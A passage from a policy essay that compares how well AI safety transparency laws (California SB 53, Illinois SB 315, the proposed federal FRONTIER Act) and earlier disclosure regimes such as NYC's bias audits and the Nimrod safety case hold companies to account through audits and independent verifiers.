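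That last condition describes AI risk well. A developer relying on SB 53's good-faith exception would probably point to its safety committee, its review procedure and the signatures on its report. This evidence is relevant, but a judge who cannot assess the model may be tempted to treat it as sufficient, without asking whether the committee has ever delayed a release.

### How a specific promise becomes a vague one

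Even a well-meaning company has reason to write vaguely. Suppose its framework contains 50 specific promises, and its staff have a 95% chance of keeping each one in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of keeping all 50 is about 8%, and the company should expect two or three breaches a year, each carrying a penalty of up to $1 million under SB 53. If it rewrites 45 of the promises in general terms and leaves five specific, its chance of a year without a provable breach rises to about 77%. Its conduct need not change at all. (The numbers are illustrative.)

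The company's lawyers will do most of the rewriting. They change "will" to "aim to" and replace a number with "appropriate". Each change is easy to defend, because tests go out of date and nobody wants a legal duty to keep running a useless one. Other companies then copy wording that a regulator has already accepted, since it is safer than anything new. The regulator's staff have many documents to read and no power to inspect test logs, so they find it easiest to check that every required topic has a heading. Once companies see that a bland paragraph under each heading is enough, they have little reason to write more.

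American courts sometimes reward this style. The health insurer Cigna told investors in general terms that it had policies for complying with the rules of Medicare, the public health programme for older Americans. Regulators later penalised it for serious failures, and investors sued. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit because the statements were too generic to rely on. A more precise description of the same policies might have given the investors a case.

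Here are two invented versions of one commitment on biological weapons. The specific version reads: "Before each release, an outside team will spend at least 15 working days testing a version without safeguards. If the model scores above 0.80, we will not release it until the safety committee has approved further safeguards in writing." The vague version reads: "We conduct robust evaluations before deployment, with external input as appropriate, and apply safeguards commensurate with the risk."

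| Possible failure | Evidence of a breach, specific version | Evidence of a breach, vague version |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders barely tested the model | A contract or invoice for fewer than 15 days | None; the company can reply that more input was not appropriate |
| They tested only the version with safeguards | The run logs | None; the wording does not name a version |
| The company ignored a high score | A release date earlier than the committee's approval | Expert testimony that the safeguards were too weak, which the company's own experts would dispute |

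An engineer with a single invoice could prove that a company had broken the specific promise. A company could break the vague one by running no biological tests, but almost any test would satisfy it. In one real case, OpenAI was accused of breaching its framework and replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

SB 53 lets developers revise a specific promise if they publish a justification. They could therefore avoid vague wording and still have room to change their methods, which they can fairly say they need.

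### What critics find missing from SB 53

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticised the act's lack of systematic checks, also objects that a company can quickly discard a commitment by publishing a new policy, even if the public is less safe as a result. The company has to give a reason, but nobody has to accept it. The steps would be the same whether the company was replacing a useless test or dropping an inconvenient one.

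ARI also argues that nothing in the act would stop a large developer from writing, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. Few companies would publish such a blunt statement, since the vague commitment on biological weapons would sound much better and leave them almost as free. The act also doesn't require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it finds in a model already in use, although the developer's own framework might. Both points follow from the lack of a minimum standard in the act.

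ARI called SB 53 a good first step for transparency, even while arguing that it should not become the federal standard. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* is harsher. It rates the act against ten principles drawn from a longer checklist, the AI Life Cycle Core Principles. The act's highest rating is "Partial", for security, transparency and cooperation. It gets "Vague" on five principles, including safety and accountability, and "Absent" on two. The analysis concludes that the act provides "disclosure of intentions", whereas the checklist calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

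The ratings depend heavily on the checklist. The act loses marks for not covering intellectual property in training data, which has little to do with catastrophes. The low accountability mark deserves more weight because it reflects the lack of an independent audit and of any requirement to trace decisions.

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, a companion essay, raises the central objection that the act requires companies to explain what they are doing but not to prove that it works. The essay's evidence from other fields is weaker. It notes that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels have not solved obesity, but a law can reduce a problem without ending it. A fairer test is whether the required documents informed anyone and whether they changed what companies did.

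### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest precedent because it makes companies publish independent checks of automated systems. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion have had to commission a bias audit every year, post a summary on their website and notify the candidates. Violations carry fines of $500 to $1,500 a day.

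The audits report an impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the most-selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but does not set a minimum.

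Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies. Under the city's rules, it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. As a result, two employers could use the same software and only one would have to publish an audit.

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, examined the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers verified the students' findings, and Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed the employers to catch anything the search had missed. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the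 time, 14 had posted an audit.

The study cannot show how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. An employer without one might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or might have paid for an audit and kept it private. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the companies that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

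The audits that employers published looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer with a bad result has a strong reason not to post it, because a job seeker's lawyer could use a low ratio in a discrimination suit, while nobody can easily punish an employer for a missing one. The researchers could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but the pattern is what one would expect if they were.

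Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and including those applicants could often have brought a tool's ratio below 0.8. Some employers and auditors also posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, erasing the record outsiders would need to compare one year with the next.

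The city agency that enforces the law did not make up for these weaknesses. The state comptroller reviewed the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary. The agency had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency.

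If the 17 problems were all real and belonged to 17 different companies, the agency passed at least 16 of 17 defective audits, or about 94%. That is close to the 95% of false claims that got through in the earlier example of a statement nobody checks, so job seekers would have learned almost nothing from the agency's approval.

Null compliance should be less of a problem for safety frameworks under SB 53, because only a handful of companies are large frontier developers and a missing framework would be obvious. It could still be a problem for incident reports. If a developer reports no critical safety incidents in a year, it may have had none, failed to notice those it had, or decided that they did not meet the definition. The public will not be able to tell which from the state's anonymised totals.

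### Statements about modern slavery

Britain's Modern Slavery Act 2015 went further in leaving the content to companies. Section 54 requires businesses with a yearly turnover of at least £36 million to publish an annual statement of what they have done to keep slavery out of their operations and supply chains. The board must approve the statement and a director must sign it. But the act only lists topics that the statement "may" cover, and it explicitly lets a company comply by stating that it has taken no steps, a freedom that ARI found implied in SB 53.

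Enforcement is weak as well. Section 54 sets no fine for failing to publish, and the government's remedy is to ask a court to order compliance. Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss reviewed the act for the Home Office in 2019. They credited section 54 with making companies more aware of slavery in their supply chains, but found that some treated it as a box-ticking exercise, and estimated that roughly 40% of eligible companies did not comply at all. They recommended removing the option that let companies report that they have taken no steps.

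The director's signature on a modern slavery statement also gives less assurance than a chief executive's certification of accounts, because hardly any evidence could refute a claim that the company "takes modern slavery seriously".

### The Nimrod safety case

A much more detailed document failed in a worse way. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had escaped into a compartment containing a very hot pipe. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, to investigate, and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

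The dangerous design was decades old, but the aircraft had a recent safety case, which military regulations had required since 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work and a Ministry of Defence team did the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

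The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how little that work achieved. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many remained. The ministry's team approved the work without reading the reports carefully and later rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off without reading any of BAE's reports. Most people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the task became what Haddon-Cave called a "paperwork" exercise.

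The Nimrod case closely matches the theory of decoupling. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that very few people at the Nimrods' home base knew the safety case existed. Across military safety cases in general, he had found documents padded to give them a "thud factor", trivial hazards given as much attention as catastrophic ones, and arguments that a machine was safe where the writers should have asked why it might not be. Auditors tended to look at the process and not the substance. A railway inspector had similarly told an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. In the terms used for AI, these auditors were providing compliance assurance when people needed adequacy assurance.

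The sceptics' most serious argument, also drawn from Nimrod, is that an empty statement can do harm. Haddon-Cave found that documents that would have looked the same whether or not the aircraft was safe had "lulled people into a sense of false security". A regulator or customer who reads that a developer has assessed its risks may likewise stop asking questions that would have seemed urgent without the report.

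### Whether the cases condemn the idea or the design

Supporters of mandated statements can reply that these regimes failed because of specific flaws that a better law could avoid. Each lacked a standard for the content, an enforcer willing to act, or a reader able to object, and some lacked more than one.

| Regime | Standard for the content | Enforcement | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | A formula for the ratio, but no minimum | Fines, but the agency relied on complaints | Job seekers, who could seldom find the audits |
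| Modern Slavery Act, section 54 | Optional topics | A court order to publish | Investors and campaigners, with no right to inspect suppliers |
| Nimrod safety case | Military safety regulations | The ministry, which was also the customer | An adviser that had not read the reports |
| SB 53 | Required topics, but no minimum | Fines, sought by the Attorney General | The public, and a state office for confidential filings |

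On this comparison, SB 53 is better designed than the slavery law. It has fines and a ban on false statements, and it applies to companies that rivals and researchers watch closely. But like the slavery law, it sets no minimum, so companies can safely use vague wording. New York's regulator could narrow that gap without a new statute by using its rule-making power to require companies to name, for each commitment, the record that would show a breach.

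Weak enforcement can also improve. New York City's agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency had a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm expects closer scrutiny of automated decisions and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. Local Law 144 had changed some conduct even before the agency made these changes. One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply with the law.

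Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable". His review concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases", keeping them short, and giving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft a major part in writing them. According to DE&S, the ministry's procurement organisation, the review also led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator. His advice to stop leaving the job to the manufacturer is hard to apply to AI, because the developer is usually the manufacturer and the only party that knows the system well enough to write the document.

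Symbolic structures can begin to shape practice even without a disaster. Meyer and Rowan allowed for this when they wrote that people who publicly support a formal commitment may also work behind the scenes to make it succeed. In *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), Tim Hallett describes an abrupt case he observed in an American primary school. The school had long professed accountability while leaving teachers alone, until a new principal began to enforce it. Practice moved closer to policy, but the change caused turmoil among the teachers. A single school is thin evidence, but it shows that decoupling can be undone.

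*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) offers broader evidence from the field Edelman studied. It tracked 708 private American workplaces between 1971 and 2002 to see which equal-opportunity measures were followed by more women and Black employees in management. Diversity training and diversity ratings for managers, which are easy to adopt for show, did little. Making a named person or committee responsible for progress was followed by broader gains and made some other measures work better. An AI framework that names the person who can stop a release might have more effect than a longer one that names nobody.

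Inspection seems to help as well. Short and Toffel, in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), studied American industrial plants that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. These findings are encouraging for companies that wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, but less so for SB 53, which relies on the threat of a fine and gives the state no inspectors.

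## The case for independent auditors, and the laws that require them

Inspectors can work for private firms instead of the state. From 2028, Illinois will require each large frontier developer to pay an outside firm to check every year whether it has followed the state's rules and its own published framework.

Companies have good reason not to publish some safety evidence. A full record of a biological weapons test could help someone build the weapon, and a detailed account of a safeguard would help people bypass it. The public therefore gets a summary that it cannot check. An auditor can promise confidentiality, read the whole record on the company's premises, and publish only a conclusion. For the Mythos 5.1 card, an auditor with the run logs could have confirmed which version of the model produced each score without publishing any test questions.

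Most readers could not judge the logs themselves, but an auditor who has run similar tests would notice if a model scored badly only because it kept refusing to answer, or if the testers stopped after an afternoon. An auditor also reviews the company every year, whereas enforcement of SB 53 starts only after a tip or a scandal.

Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, that the public now relies "almost entirely" on what developers choose to tell it. Supporters of independent audits often compare AI auditors to accountants. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, argues in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* (2026) that accounting firms stake their reputations on every signature, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after signing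 off on Enron's books. The example also weakens the argument, because the danger of collapse did not stop Andersen from signing.

California twice came close to requiring audits, in the vetoed SB 1047 and in a July 2025 draft of SB 53 that would have introduced them in 2030. New York later dropped its audit requirement. Illinois then became the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Skadden explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

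### Illinois's audit clause

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. It copies most of California's definitions and duties, including the $500 million revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. The duty to publish a framework begins on January 1, 2028. The duty to hire an auditor begins that day or 90 days after a company first counts as large, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public report could come much later.

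Any outside firm may do the audit if it has "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety. The firm needs no licence, and no official approves the developer's choice. An accounting firm that contracted a few safety researchers might qualify.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, so a firm that owned shares in a developer could not audit it. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term covers a firm that earns most of its income from other work for the developer. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. This rule prohibits a bonus for a clean report but does not stop a developer from hiring a different auditor after a bad one.

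The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. But it may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and restricting copying and even note-taking. These limits protect real secrets, but an auditor without notes would find it hard to defend a critical finding six months later. The clause does not mention staff interviews or use of the model itself, although an auditor could argue that the general duty to provide access covers some of this.

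The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the relevant section of the act. It must describe and explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have been given the power to carry out the framework. That check is sensible, given the evidence from equal-opportunity programmes that making a named person responsible is more effective than training or ratings.

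The report must list the people who worked on the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest, and describe the methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. A reader could then see whether the auditor had examined test logs or only policy documents. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. But the Illinois act fines only developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report.

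Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Those officials may ask to see the report, but the act entitles them only to a redacted version. The developer keeps the full text for as long as a frontier model is in use and five years afterwards. The act exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit.

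### What an Illinois audit leaves open

The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, that phrase refers to a rulebook that covers matters such as how much evidence an auditor needs before signing. Frontier AI safety has hardly anything comparable. The Transparency Coalition considers a voluntary 2023 framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology the only generally recognised one for managing AI risk. That framework guides companies in managing risk but doesn't set out how to audit them. Until someone writes auditing rules, two competent auditors could examine the same developer, do very different amounts of work, and both claim to have met the standard.

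OpenAI's proposal for a federal law also includes third-party audits and has a similar gap. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that the proposal's obligations are really a sequence with "unstated prerequisites", though they look like a list.

A more basic limit is that the Illinois audit gives assurance only about compliance. The act requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they review the adequacy of their safeguards before releasing a model. An auditor can confirm that the review took place, who attended and what they read, but does not have to report whether the reviewers reached the right conclusion.

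There may be a way around this, because the auditor checks compliance with all of the act's Section 10, which bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A demanding auditor could decide that this requires checking whether the company's evidence supports a claim that a risk is "low". A cautious auditor would probably accept the company's good faith. The section does not make clear which of them is right. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15, so the auditor would not have to check whether the developer told the state about them in time. The auditor could still check whether the developer followed its own procedures for identifying incidents, because the framework must cover those procedures.

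An audit could even make vague wording more attractive. The invented company with 50 specific promises, each with a 95% chance of being kept, can expect about 2.5 breaches a year. Suppose, for illustration, that one breach in ten is discovered without an audit and eight in ten with one. The audited company would be caught twice a year instead of about once every four years, and each finding would go into a signed report that the Attorney General can read. The company could respond by keeping its promises more carefully, or by making fewer of them. A compliance audit works better when someone other than the company sets a minimum for what the framework must promise, but Illinois, like California, sets no such minimum.

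### The federal FRONTIER Act

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would set that minimum. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* tracking page lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks and would review them every year.

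The bill sorts frontier developers into tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous three years. A company has to pass the thresholds for both to enter a higher tier.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Regular outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | None |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Compliance audit every year |
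| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Compliance audit every year, and an adequacy assessment at least every six months |

Much of the clause on compliance audits matches the Illinois act word for word, including the rules on competence, financial interests and pay. The federal version adds access to the developer's personnel and systems. Its scope is narrower, however, because the auditor checks only whether the developer followed its framework. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, compares this audit to a professor glancing at an essay to confirm that the student has answered the question, which takes far less work than judging whether the argument is sound.

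That harder job would go to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license to assess AI developers. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would prescribe and check corrections, and how it would keep up with changes in the technology. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

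Each very large developer would then hire a licensed IVO of its own choosing. The IVO could ask for unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would have to describe in its report any material limits on what it saw. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. Anthropic, by contrast, could edit METR's summary of its tests on Mythos 5.2.

After receiving a report, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate, and the developer must pass that opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the report. If the IVO later decides that a favourable finding no longer holds, for instance because a model has developed a new ability, it must report this within seven days. If it finds a failure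 that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

Of the measures covered here, only this one clearly obliges an outsider to say whether a developer's precautions are good enough. The bill defines good enough as mitigation that makes a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and magnitude of both. In symbols, if B is the value of the benefits in a year, p the yearly probability of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause, the mitigation is acceptable when

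B > p × L.

Suppose the benefits are worth $20 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The mitigation is acceptable if the yearly probability of a catastrophe is below 2%. An IVO that estimates the probability at 1% would approve the developer, and one that estimates it at 3% would not. Ten years without a catastrophe would do little to show which estimate was right. These figures are invented, but a real IVO would also have to choose values for all three quantities, and the value it chose for the benefits could alone decide the result. The test also allows a more useful model to carry more risk.

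An unfavourable opinion would not by itself stop a release. The bill requires the developer to publish a redacted report and respond to the recommendations, but does not directly require the developer to follow them. The Under Secretary's rules could make corrective action compulsory in some circumstances. Without such a rule, the developer could publish the criticism and go ahead with the release, unless the danger was imminent enough for an emergency order.

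The federal bill's fines are higher than those in the state laws. The maximum is $1 million per violation, but each day a violation continues counts as a separate one. In the earlier example, a false statement was worth $7.6 million to a company. If an audit raised the chance of proving the violation from 10% to 50%, the expected fine under SB 53 would still be only $500,000. Under the federal bill, the expected fine would exceed the company's gain once the violation had lasted 16 days.

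### Gaps in the federal bill

A developer would have to hire an IVO starting a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on a client, or 90 days after the developer reaches the top tier, whichever is later. If Congress passed the bill on the first day of 2027 and the Under Secretary used the full 180 days to write the rules, the first assessment reports might not arrive until late 2028. If no applicant qualified for a license, there would be no reports. The bill's sponsors evidently foresaw a shortage of IVOs, because the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

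King, who wants the House to pass the bill, finds two loopholes in its definitions. First, a research company could spend well over $10 billion and still escape the top tier because it had not yet sold anything. King would apply the top tier's duty to any company that met either the spending or the sales threshold. Second, the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but never lower it, even though better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing. King suggests letting the Under Secretary lower the threshold too, and classing a model as frontier if tests show it has dangerous abilities.

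The tiers spare smaller companies unnecessary work, according to a statement of support published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required every large frontier developer to hire a licensed IVO to check its compliance and the adequacy of its framework, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The new bill requires licensed assessors for only a handful of companies and lets the rest use unlicensed auditors.

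Critics of the earlier draft objected most to its override of state laws, and more than 200 state legislators signed a letter against that provision. King reports that the FRONTIER Act narrows the override to new state rules on matters such as auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosures. Even without that provision, developers might not need two audits. Illinois lets a company comply by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, if that law requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

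### Laws and promises that ask less of an auditor

Several other measures concern auditors but don't require them to judge a developer's safety. The table compares these measures with the Illinois act and the federal bill.

| Measure | Who must hire an outsider | What the outsider must conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, from 2028 | Whether the developer substantially complied with Section 10 of the act |
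| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Large and very large developers, if it passes | Whether the developer substantially complied with its framework |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Very large developers, if it passes | Whether risk mitigation is adequate for the benefits to outweigh the risk |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Nothing yet |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | Nothing yet |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Whether internal controls are working |

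California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on September 9, 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). SB 813 asks the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, sets rules for their independence and integrity, and bans anyone unregistered from offering or conducting AI audits. Neither law requires frontier developers to commission an audit.

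This order has some merit, because California's working groups could produce the standards that Illinois's auditors will need in 2028, and those auditors would be free to use them. But registration is a weaker check than a licence under the federal bill, which would require an official to approve the auditor's methods in advance.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend a bill. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider one in early 2027.

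The White House has relied on a promise, a two-page accord that President Donald Trump signed on September 29, 2026, with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls, and have an independent board committee read the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

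The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) treats it as a continuation of self-regulation. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

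At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). They will announce a plan for their technical controls by the same date and have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027. Each company will therefore choose its auditor before settling what the auditor will check, and it will write the standards itself. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

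The accord and the December statement also describe the auditor's job differently. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. Under the December statement, the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds broader. An auditor could truthfully report that every control worked as designed while the model remained dangerous in a way none of them covered.

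Still, the accord may produce the first audits of this kind, a year before Illinois requires any. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before the law requires one, and the accord gives six companies a reason to do so. If the companies published the results, other auditors could learn which methods had worked. But Mascellino writes that the auditors report to the company's board, and mentions no duty to publish.

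### Competing private regulators

The idea behind IVOs is older than the bills. In 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets". Under their proposal, as King summarises it, the government would set objectives and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way to meet them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. Elected officials would decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists would work out how to measure and reduce it.

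Hadfield and Clark were trying to avoid two problems. Legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and companies that regulate themselves answer to nobody outside the company. A private regulator could hire experts, pay them well, and replace a bad test without waiting for a new law. If one IVO developed a better measure than the DNA-fragment test that Anthropic intends to retire, it could use the new measure as soon as the Under Secretary approved, and its rivals would have a reason to catch up. Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it would create a competitive marketplace of verifiers.

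Competition improves a product when the customer wants it to be good. Here the customer is the developer being examined, which may not want a strict examiner. The public does, but it has no say in the choice. King argues that no developer would choose an IVO with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, or one that charged more than its rivals. That is probably true, but a developer with something to hide would also avoid an IVO known for finding problems.

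A small calculation shows how much this could matter. If the government assigned the auditor from the earlier example, who passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, a pass would raise an observer's confidence from 80% to about 95%. Now suppose the developer can quietly sound out five such auditors, whose errors are independent, and hire whichever one is ready to approve it. The chance that at least one would pass a false claim is

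1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Nearly every true claim would also get at least one auditor's approval, so a pass would raise confidence only to about 86%. The loss comes entirely from letting the developer choose an auditor after it knows their answers, since none of the five has lowered its standards or taken a bribe. Real developers could not shop around so freely, because a proper assessment takes weeks of access to confidential material. But they might not need to if one auditor's methods were known to be easy.

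The FRONTIER Act's main safeguard is the IVO's licence, which the Under Secretary would have to revoke if the IVO lost its independence, failed to follow its plan in an important way, or used obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This exception would give an IVO a strong reason to record every weakness it notices. It could also encourage IVOs to protect themselves with long lists of minor recommendations, like the trivial hazards that padded the military safety cases Haddon-Cave criticised.

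The threat of revocation is weak if nobody can tell that an assessment was wrong, which may be hard without a catastrophe or a near miss. Lawsuits would add little pressure. The bill makes licensed IVOs immune from claims over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, unless someone proves by clear and convincing evidence that an IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. An IVO that followed its obligations and the official rules could not lose such a case. Some protection is understandable, because a small organisation could not survive a claim for billions of dollars and might refuse to do the work. But it means that IVOs would be disciplined almost entirely by the risk of losing their licence or reputation.

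The bill leaves the detailed rules on IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. It bans compliance auditors from taking payment that depends on results but does not repeat the ban for IVOs, so the Under Secretary would need to add one.

Repeating assessments would be a better defence against shopping. The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time, including to "reproduce or validate" an earlier finding. If the Under Secretary assigned a second IVO to recheck every developer that had passed, a false claim would have to get past both the developer's chosen auditor and an assigned one. In the example, the share of false claims that succeeded would fall from 67% to about 13%, lower than the 20% that a single assigned auditor lets through. The benefit shrinks if both IVOs use the same flawed test, because the second would tend to repeat the first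 one's mistake. The bill also does not require a different IVO to do the rechecking.

The government would need technical staff to decide which assessments to repeat and what to do when two IVOs disagreed. King wants Congress to invest heavily in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that develops tests for advanced AI, so that officials and IVOs have respected methods to draw on. The earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for it and given it a role in overseeing IVOs. The FRONTIER Act gives that role to the Under Secretary, whose office does not exist yet.

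## The case for government examiners instead of private auditors

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which criticised SB 53 for lacking a minimum standard and systematic checks, wants the government to train its own examiners before it relies on anyone else's. ARI proposed this in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its August 2026 blueprint for a federal law.

Company records can show whether a developer kept its promises, but whether those promises were good enough depends on how much risk the public should bear. A private firm that decided this would be making policy for people who never chose the firm and cannot remove it. ARI therefore says that the government should never delegate decisions about whether promises are good enough.

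ARI sees no healthy market of independent verification organizations (IVOs) today and is unsure that one will ever emerge. The Institute for Security and Technology made a similar point about OpenAI's proposal for federal law, which relies on outside assessors: most of what would make that system work "has yet to be built", and policymakers would have to do much of the building anyway.

### ARI's three phases

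The blueprint covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Their frameworks would have to address five areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. For each area, the developer would explain why its tests are sufficient, which results would make it act, and when it would notify federal authorities. It would also name an officer responsible for the framework.

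A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and update them on a fixed cycle. Technical requirements could change as the science improved, but the margin of safety could never fall below the previous cycle's. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard worked, the regulator could require it of every developer in the next cycle. That would help a careful company whose rivals were less careful, although it might lead a company to keep quiet about a safeguard it did not want to be required to use.

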